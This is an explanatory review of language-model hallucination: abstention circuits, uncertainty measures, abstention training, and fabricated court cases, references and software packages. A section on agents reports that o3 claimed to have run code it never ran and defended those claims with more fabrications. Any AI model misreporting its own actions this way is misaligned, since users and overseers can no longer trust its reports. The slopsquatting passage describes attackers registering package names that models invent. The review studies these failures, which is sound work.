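Whether the user wants faithfulness depends on the task. A lawyer who asks for a summary of the other side's brief needs its claims reported unchanged, including the false ones. A patient who pastes in a leaflet with a misprinted dose needs the model to point out the mistake. Often the best reply gives the document's claim and adds that it is wrong. FaithEval would mark that reply as correct because it contains the expected answer, but FACTS Grounding could fail it for using outside knowledge.

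A model that favors its training over a supplied document can also make errors when the document is right. Companies use retrieval largely to supply facts that have changed since the knowledge cutoff, such as a new price or an amended law. The model can fail to distinguish these updates from false statements, since both conflict with what it learned. If it corrects the misprinted leaflet from memory, it may also replace a newly revised dose in another leaflet with the old one. Developers can't prevent these errors simply by making the model rely more or less on documents. The model needs other evidence, such as the document's date and publisher.

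### Agents that report work they did not do

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, such as opening files and running commands, and a log of those steps normally stays in its prompt. A tester can check the agent's final report against this log, just as they would check a summary against its source document. If the agent reports that all the tests passed but the log contains no test run, the claim is an intrinsic hallucination.

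Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Transluce, found in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that o3 often claimed to have run code, although they had given it no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. When users questioned such claims, o3 tended to defend them with further fabrications.

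When it released GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) tested for related behaviour by removing the images from questions about scientific figures. The o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a large sample of conversations typical of ChatGPT's traffic, OpenAI classed 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 2.1% of GPT-5's responses with reasoning enabled. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models. The 2026 experiment on search tools that decline to return results found the same problem in Search-R1, which described findings it had never received.

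OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's actions or reasoning, whether or not the model "knew" better. MASK, by contrast, counts a false statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's answers to neutral questions. A tester could apply MASK's criterion to an agent by copying the finished session several times and asking each copy, in neutral terms, which commands it had run. "Deception" is the better word if the copies agree that they ran no tests, or if the model's reasoning shows that it noticed this and decided to hide it.

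"Confabulation" is the better word if the copies give conflicting accounts or if the log is no longer in the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that missing context could explain some of o3's inventions. The system discarded o3's written reasoning after each turn, so when a user asked how it had reached an earlier answer, o3 no longer had that reasoning and may have made up a plausible explanation.

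For someone relying on the agent's report, the distinction matters less than whether the work was done. The software that runs the agent can display the test results directly, so nobody has to rely on the agent's account of them.

### Real sources behind wrong claims

To address chatbots' invention of court cases, legal research companies offered tools that search a database of real cases and pass the results to a language model. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested that promise by putting 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4, which had no legal database. The questions included ordinary research problems, questions about recent changes in the law, and questions with false premises.

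Magesh and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it gets the law wrong or cites a source that doesn't support the claim. This definition is broader than HalluLens's because it also counts a response that faithfully repeats an overruled case. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's tool on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so more than 40% of its remaining answers contained a hallucination.

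A real case that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than an invented one, which can be exposed by searching for its name. The real case's link, judges and date are all correct, so the reader has to open it to discover that it decided something else or that a later court overruled it. Every citation in an answer could lead to a real document, as LexisNexis promised, and the answer could still be wrong. One question included the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the 2015 Supreme Court decision that legalised same-sex marriage. She was in the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and invented grounds for her dissent.

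The tests took place in 2024, and the companies have since changed their products. Magesh and colleagues also chose many of the questions for their difficulty, so the rates don't show how often a lawyer would have encountered an error in routine work.

More recent models still make mistakes when using general web search. FACTS Search, another test by Cheng and colleagues, gives every model the same search engine and leaves out questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without it. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions correctly and gave no definite answer to 4.4%, which leaves about 12% wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus got fewer right, 73.2%, but also fewer wrong, about 10%, because it more often gave no definite answer. GPT-5.1 got about a quarter wrong.

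Retrieval helps most when the model lacks a fact and a reliable document states it plainly. It can supply an obscure date or the result of a recent election, and it makes wholly invented sources less likely. It doesn't ensure that the search finds the right document, that the document is true, or that the model reads it correctly and refrains from answering when the answer isn't there. Readers can use citations to catch some of these errors, but only if they open the source and read the relevant passage.

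## Whether models register what they do not know

If a model's internal state differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't, the model could use that difference to determine when to search, when to rely on a supplied document and when to abstain. Fabrication would then be partly a failure to act on available information, and developers could reduce it without teaching the model new facts. Without such a difference, only an outside check could separate fabricated answers from remembered ones.

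Researchers look for gaps in a model's knowledge by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and how much its answers vary. Here, a model "registers" a gap if a tester can detect it from either source. This doesn't imply that the model is aware of anything.

### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gave the first account of a mechanism for recognising names. It studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders. At each point in a text, a model's activations form a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything recognisable. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the whole list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary, with a penalty for using many at once. The resulting patterns, called features, are often active on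 one recognisable kind of text.

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested Gemma on facts about each. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They then looked for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other, across all four kinds of name. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers. One was active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on made-up names such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

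To find out whether these features affect the model's behaviour, the researchers added them to the activations of Gemma's chat version, a technique called steering, and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter model abstain almost every time. Adding the "known" feature reduced abstention only slightly, though it could lead the model to fabricate. For example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, but made up an answer with the "known" feature added. When the researchers changed the model's weights so that no part of it could produce the "unknown" feature, abstention fell sharply.

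The sparse autoencoders were trained on the pretrained model, but the features they found controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. Pretraining apparently produced a signal for unfamiliar names, which post-training then connected to replies such as "I don't have access to that information".

The "unknown" feature also interfered with recall. Attention heads are model components that move information from one place in the text to another, and some carry facts about a name to the point where the answer begins. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names.

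The steering was strong, with the added feature about twice the size of the existing activations. Its effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments therefore show that the features can control abstention in small models, but reveal little about how much they matter in much larger ones.

Recognising a name is also different from knowing a particular fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that distinguished the chat model's right answers from its wrong ones. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one in the correct order 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on sentences about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

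When asked to answer yes or no on whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, Gemma favoured "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the signal changed this preference only a little. Asking a model whether it knows something is therefore a poor substitute for examining its activations.

### Familiar names in Claude

Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, by tracing how features in one layer strengthen or suppress those in later layers. Its report, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), describes circuits that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar entities and so determine whether the model answers a factual question or says it does not know. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined unfamiliar questions by default, but "known entity" circuits could override that default, sometimes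 wrongly.

A name such as Michael Jordan activates features that suppress the model's default of declining to answer, so the model answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose name can be familiar enough to suppress this default even when the model lacks the fact that the user wants.

If this explanation is right, models should fabricate most about names they recognise but know little about. That fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models abstained more on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. The explanation might also account for GPT-4o accepting so many of HalluLens's mixed species names, if their real halves seemed familiar. But nobody appears to have traced how GPT-4o produced those answers, and its weights are not public. Anthropic examined individual prompts in one model, which can show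 that a mechanism exists but not what share of fabrications it causes.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly a model leans towards answering before it writes anything. At that point, every possible first token has a score, called a logit, and a higher score means a higher probability. The researchers listed the tokens that commonly begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unanswerable" or "Insufficient evidence". They treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. For a prompt x, the commit-abstain margin is

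Δ(x) = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token.

The model leans towards answering if the margin is zero or more, and towards abstaining if it is negative. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, so the best answering token was about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one (e^3.25 ≈ 26), and the model answered. Across the experiments, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

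Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. KUQ contains questions with no definite answer, SQuAD 2.0 includes questions whose answer is not in the passage provided, and MuSiQue includes questions that need several documents, one of which is missing. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. But it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

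The researchers conclude that the failure is one of control rather than knowledge, because the model contains information about answerability and answers anyway. This is only partly convincing. An AUROC of 0.811 means the margin ranks almost one in five pairs of questions the wrong way round, so the signal may have been missing or misleading in some of the failures. A model could also recognize some unanswerable questions from their wording, such as questions about the distant future, without having any estimate of its own knowledge.

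To find the parts of the model responsible for the margin, Nguyen and colleagues gave each attention head and MLP sublayer an adjustable gate that could weaken its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate and, in a separate run, to close every gate. A component whose gate stayed open despite pressure to close counted as commitment-promoting, and one whose gate stayed closed despite pressure to open counted as abstention-promoting. The researchers call these components the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of the components they considered.

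The components that promote committing to an answer were mostly in earlier layers. According to the researchers, a tendency to answer builds up first, and the correction comes late and is often too weak to reverse it.

When the researchers moderately amplified the abstention-promoting components, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions on which they abstained rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. When the researchers amplified these components a thousandfold, the models still answered some unanswerable questions. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions. Ferrando and colleagues found the reverse pattern in Gemma, where abstention was easy to induce and hard to suppress. The two experiments used different questions and interventions, so their results don't contradict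 each other, but neither pattern necessarily holds for language models generally.

The label "commitment-promoting" is also too simple. Removing those components mostly turned abstentions into answers, when it should have made the models abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the components carrying much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, so that removing them leaves the model unable to distinguish the two.

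They also trained a small neural network to decide, from the circuit's activity, whether the model should answer. It was right on 81.4% of held-out questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A network trained on the same number of randomly chosen components from outside the circuit was right on 69.4%, so the choice of components mattered. But HaMI, an existing detector that uses the model's full activations, reached 79.2%, only 2.2 percentage points below the circuit-based network.

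Most of the gain came from answering more questions, as the network cut abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The published averages imply that it would still have answered about a quarter of the unanswerable ones, compared with 30% before. At the threshold the researchers chose, it therefore reduced excessive caution more than fabrication. It transferred fairly well to two other datasets, where it beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points, including on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

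None of these tests used HalluLens's invented names. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, so their results do not cover cases such as a model giving the wrong birthday for a real person.

### Semantic entropy

Many methods treat disagreement among a model's own answers as a sign of fabrication. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023 and a widely cited *Nature* paper developed in 2024, measures disagreement in meaning and ignores differences in wording. The tester asks the same question several times with some randomness in the model's choice of words. A second model then groups the answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. If P(C) is the share of probability that belongs to group C, then

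semantic entropy = −sum of P(C) × log P(C) over all groups.

DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays for Adam Kalai: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. If the three answers are equally probable, each forms a group with a probability of 1/3, and the entropy is log 3, or 1.10 using natural logarithms. If a fourth attempt produced "the third of July", it would join the first group because it means the same date. The probabilities would become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the entropy would fall to 1.04. If all four answers had meant 3 July, the entropy would be zero.

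A model that answers "Paris" every time it is asked for the capital of France would also get an entropy of zero. The method can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one that the model gives consistently. Such errors can arise when a model has learned a popular myth or an outdated fact from its training data, or when it strongly prefers one guess.

The *Nature* paper defines confabulations as wrong answers that vary between samples, which excludes consistent fabrications. Kim and colleagues' nearly opposite definition covers the errors that semantic entropy is least likely to detect.

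High entropy can also occur when a model's answers are all correct. A request to name a river in France has many correct answers, and a model that can produce them all may give a different one each time.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, semantic entropy was barely better than chance at identifying unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.53. A model may give much the same answer every time to an unanswerable question. It may also word its answer to an answerable question in different ways that the method fails to match when it groups answers by meaning.

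### Uncertainty measures on HalluLens

Agnimo and colleagues tested semantic entropy and 45 other uncertainty measures on HalluLens's three new tasks and on RAGTruth. They used three small, old models (Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2).

The table shows how well five measures and response length separated bad responses from good ones, given as AUROC averaged over the three models. For LongWiki, a response is bad if its F1@32 is below 50%.

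| Measure | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Semantic density | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Attention score | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

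Sequence probability, the simplest of these measures, treats a response as uncertain if its exact words were improbable. Claim-conditioned probability measures how many of the alternative words the model might have chosen would have changed the meaning. Semantic density measures how closely other sampled answers resemble the response in meaning. The attention score is calculated from the model's attention weights.

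The measures worked best on short factual questions and poorly on long texts. Semantic density had the highest score in the table for PreciseWikiQA but did worse than chance on invented names. For a given model, the measures' rankings on different tasks were only weakly correlated, with an average Kendall correlation of about 0.1. Good performance on trivia questions is therefore little reason to trust a measure on questions about things that don't exist.

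The scores for invented names are also less useful than they look. In this task, a response is good if the model abstains and bad if it accepts the name, so a measure can score well just by detecting an abstention that is already visible in the response. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.70, perhaps because abstentions and invented descriptions tend to differ in length. A more informative test would check whether a measure separates answers about invented names from answers about real ones.

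Abstentions on this task were also rare. Llama 2 7B abstained on only 72 of 2,000 questions about invented names, so its scores depend on a small number of good responses.

Longer responses were more likely to contain hallucinations on RAGTruth too. Among Llama 2 13B's responses, 27% of the shortest fifth contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Within each fifth, length barely predicted hallucination. A measure that appears to detect uncertainty may therefore partly measure length, so testers should compare it with a simple word count.

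### Reasoning models and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning models for reasoning made them worse at abstaining, or declining to answer, by an average of 24%, even though reasoning gives a model a chance to notice that it lacks an answer before it replies. The study tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, covering unknown answers, missing details, false premises, matters of opinion and outdated information. Abstention got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers explicitly train reasoning models. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

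One possible reason is that this kind of training usually rewards a correct final answer, so a guess can be rewarded while "I don't know" is not, as in the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues criticise. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't, which resembles Nguyen and colleagues' result.

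These findings date from 2025, and reasoning doesn't always have this effect. The reasoning models Jung and Gonen tested did well when asked directly whether an invented term existed but badly when asked what it meant. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning on than off. The effect of reasoning probably depends on what developers reward during training.

### Training models to abstain

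The obvious remedy is to reward models for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored -1, and "I don't know" scored r, which the researchers varied.

A model with a probability q of being right can expect 2q − 1 points from answering, so answering is worthwhile only if

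q > (1 + r)/2.

The table gives this threshold for four values of r, with the results on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. All figures except r are percentages.

| r | Threshold | Granite 2B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen 3 4B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
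| 0 | 50 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

At r = −0.5, a blind guess among four options is as good as abstaining, and neither model abstained. At r = 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, which made it useless. Abstaining was still a reasonable way to earn reward for a model that was usually right less than half the time and had a limited ability to tell which answers were right.

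Qwen did better, but its caution also meant fewer right answers. Before training, when the prompt allowed "I don't know", it got 65.4% of the questions right and 27.3% wrong. Training with r = 0.3 cut both figures by about 17 percentage points, so the model lost roughly one right answer for each wrong answer it avoided. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, its score would have stayed at about 38 points per hundred questions. If each wrong answer lost three points, its score would have risen from −17 to 17.

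The method failed at first on open-ended mathematics problems because Granite almost never wrote "I don't know", so the training had almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on MedMCQA examples before reinforcement learning, with a random 30% of the correct answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, wrong answers on the mathematics problems fell from 54% to 26%, and correct answers fell from 46% to 35%. But random replacement also teaches a model to abstain on questions it can answer. All these results come from about 100 test questions per dataset, so small differences are weak evidence.

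In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model to abstain improves its judgement about when to do so. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged, estimate its confidence in each answer, and withhold answers that fall below a threshold. A model that answers 5% of questions will usually make fewer errors than one that answers 80%, even if its judgement is no better, so Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches at the same answer rate. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

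TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, had a lower error rate than withholding the untrained models' low-confidence answers. But it was no better at deciding when to abstain than semantic entropy, one of the measures of confidence used. Of the questions on which the TruthRL models abstained, the untrained models had got 84.3% wrong. Of the answers withheld using semantic entropy, 84.6% were wrong, compared with 59.5% of those withheld using the models' plain probabilities. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving more correct answers. Semantic entropy had done poorly on unanswerable questions, so its good result here suggests that it is much more useful when questions have definite answers.

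Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and withheld low-confidence answers afterwards. They estimated confidence with a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activations. At matched answer rates, this method had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is small, and TruthRL did slightly better on average for two of the three models. A stronger reason to separate training from withholding is that a hospital and a quiz app could use the same model with different confidence thresholds.

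Abstention training offered little control of this kind. Zhang and colleagues trained separate TruthRL models with abstention rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On TriviaQA, the three versions of Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9% of the questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the answer rates for the three rewards were within 5 points of one another. In the ninth, the model answered more questions when abstaining earned more, the opposite of the intended effect. Che and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues cite, say the rates collapse into a narrow range because the signal that should keep adjusting the model fades during training.

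Jha and colleagues found almost the opposite, as Granite's abstention rate went from 0% to 100% when the reward rose. Their models chose from a short list that included "I don't know", while Zhang and colleagues' models answered open questions, and the training methods also differed. A developer could not rely on the choice of reward to produce the intended level of caution in either study.

Training for accuracy often made the models' probabilities and semantic entropy less useful for identifying wrong answers, especially for Llama 3.1 8B. Probes held up better because the researchers refitted them to each trained model. Some information about likely errors therefore remained in the activations even when the outputs had become less informative. Using that information requires access to the activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Developers have both, but users of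 a closed commercial model can only compare repeated answers, which costs several times as much as asking once.

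## Fabrications in court filings, references, software and medicine

Chatbot users usually get one fluent answer to a question, and few ask again to compare. An invented detail is most likely to do harm if it is specific enough to look real, the user can't easily check it, and someone acts on it, for instance by filing a brief or installing a program. Reported incidents show how this happens, but measuring how often it happens requires tests or systematic audits.

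### Invented cases in court

The first well-known incident was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's personal injury lawsuit against an airline. His lawyers filed a brief that relied on several court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined them $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of such cases. It listed 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a software vendor. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 in late December 2025, so the number tripled in under ten months.

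In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin includes a decision if the court found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on material an AI had made up. He leaves out mere allegations, except in some cases where judges may have used AI themselves. He also leaves out fake citations that no court linked to AI. Courts sometimes infer that link. In an Israeli case about a judgment that did not exist, the judge wrote that he could not see how such an error could occur without AI.

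Invented decisions are the most common problem. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reported that, when the database held about 1,800 cases, about 1,500 involved fabricated case law, about 750 involved misrepresentations of real decisions and about 500 involved false quotations. Some filings have all three problems.

None of these numbers measures how often a filing written with AI contains a fabrication. The count depends on how many people use AI for filings, how often it invents something, how often they miss it, how often an opponent or judge notices, and whether the court's decision reaches Charlotin. If AI use doubled while each AI-assisted filing became half as likely to contain a fabrication, the count would stay the same. If judges checked more citations, it would rise even if fabrications were no more common. Members of the public also contribute cases (The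 Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026), so publicity may add to the total. Measuring the rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings. Tests of the specialist legal research tools don't provide this rate, because they measured the answers before any lawyer had reviewed them.

Fabricated cases can be hard to spot because they suit the argument so well. In one Mississippi case, the judge grew suspicious because the fake decisions were more on point than the real ones the plaintiff cited. In Hawaii, a lawyer cited a non-existent *Greenspan v. Greenspan* with volume and page numbers in the correct format, but the numbers belonged to other cases. Many of the people who file fabricated cases would also have trouble checking them. Of 23 entries in the database from May 2025, 14 concern people who represented themselves,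 probably without access to a commercial legal database.

Lawyers have less excuse for fake citations, and some of the penalties have grown. The Sixth Circuit appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each for more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in a dispute about a fireworks show, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*. The National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* (2026) describes worse outcomes. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York federal court ruled against a party by default because its lawyer kept filing false citations, even when ordered to explain the earlier ones. In an Alabama bankruptcy case, a lawyer from a large firm lost a motion that misrepresented the law, then filed a request for reconsideration that contained more fabrications. Her firm paid over $55,000 of the other side's legal fees.

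The New Mexico high court found that ChatGPT had also invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Straight Arrow News reports that two federal judges, one in Mississippi and one in New Jersey, likewise failed to verify an AI's output and issued rulings full of errors as a result.

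### References to papers that do not exist

Academic references are easier to audit than court filings because researchers can collect millions of published papers and look up the cited titles.

Models readily invent references when asked for them. In a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), which summarises the test, adds that the fabricated references always named a real journal. In *GhostCite* (2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 models, most of them released in 2025, for computer science references. The share of references with no matching title ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 51% for GPT-5.

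These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Each prompt required 10, 20 or 30 references in a fixed format, so a model that could produce only six real ones had little opportunity to leave out the rest. Knowledge cutoffs also contributed. Of the references that the models dated to 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025.

Published papers contain far fewer fabricated references, partly because most of their references do not come from a chatbot and partly because people remove some of the bad ones. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 references, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month searching for them by hand. Of these, 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 (29%) were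 invalid. Of the invalid references, 136 were real works with wrong details, and the rest could not be traced. Overall, 604 papers (1.07%) had at least one invalid reference.

False positives were even more common in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers that applied a conservative standard and confirmed 30 of 464 suspected fabricated references. One of the 30 has a real title and the right conference but every author is wrong, so a search by title would have missed it.

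A reference confirmed not to exist did not necessarily come from an AI. One of Xu and colleagues' examples appeared in a 2022 paper for a conference held before ChatGPT's release. Another 16 papers gave the same wrong title for a well-known machine learning paper, possibly because the "cite" button on a popular review site supplied it. On average, 0.89% of papers contained an invalid reference in 2020–2024, compared with 1.61% in 2025. If the earlier average reflects human error, AI could account for the invalid references in roughly 105 of the 14,607 papers from 2025.

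Peer reviewers missed fabricated references even at an AI conference. GPTZero, a company that makes AI detection tools, found 100 of them in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers were fabricated. They measured the share of cited titles with no match in two large databases or Google Scholar, then subtracted the background rate, which is the share with no match before language models came into wide use. If 1.0% had no match before and 1.4% have none now, the estimate is 0.4%. This method doesn't determine whether any particular reference is fabricated.

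By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. In PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers, it was 0.27%. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming the trend through August continued. Most affected papers had only a few such references, so a small number of worthless manuscripts can't explain the increase.

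Subtracting the old rate of unmatched references removes ordinary errors only if their rate stayed constant. If researchers had also begun to cite more obscure material, some of those references would be mistaken for fabrications. That is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested AI use.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers for fabricated references and published the results as a letter in *The Lancet*. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The automated system they used had a precision of 91%, which would imply that about 360 of the 4,046 were false alarms. Retraction Watch's *One in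 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023. By 2025 the share had risen to one in 458, and over the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277.

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in their Lancet audit, which covered more than three years. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that the Lancet audit verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed ID, two kinds of identifying number. This is one likely reason for the difference. A paper that does not exist has no number of its own, so the audit probably missed many fabricated references, and its figure is best treated as a minimum.

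Few of these references are removed later. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected. Some non-existent papers now have entries in Google Scholar because published papers cite them. A future model could learn such a reference from its training data and repeat it, as chatbots repeated claims from the planted papers on bixonimania.

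### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers install ready-made packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, but code written by language models sometimes names packages that do not exist. Ravichander and colleagues investigated where these false names come from. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they occur in 576,000 code samples generated with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Of all the packages named in the code, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

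The invented packages had 205,474 different names, and Slashdot reports that 43% recurred across multiple queries. Anyone can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, so an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that a model often invents and wait for programmers to follow the model's advice. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting". A name that came up only once would be of little use to an attacker. Once an attacker has registered a name, checking that the package exists no longer protects the programmer.

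Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Invented, of packages named | Answers with an invented package | No usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
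| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in the first column and the lowest in the second because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Excluding those prompts, 3.1% of its answers named an invented package, compared with 2.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

The best commercial models had hardly improved in two years. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate in the original study, 3.59%, almost the same as Haiku's. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, did about as well as the commercial ones, but smaller open models may not have caught up. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including some with fewer than two billion parameters, and 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Supplying retrieved information cut the rate to 11.5%, while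 DoLa, a word-selection method designed to make models more factual, raised it to 32.3%.

Both studies show how easily testers can overcount invented packages. Python's standard library modules need no installation and may be missing from the registry. Without a check for them, the 24.7% figure would have been 32.3%. A package's registered name can also differ from the name used in code. For example, programmers install PyYAML but write "import yaml". In earlier versions of the paper, Churilov counted some correct names of this kind as inventions. Correcting for them, and for packages missing from an outdated list, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

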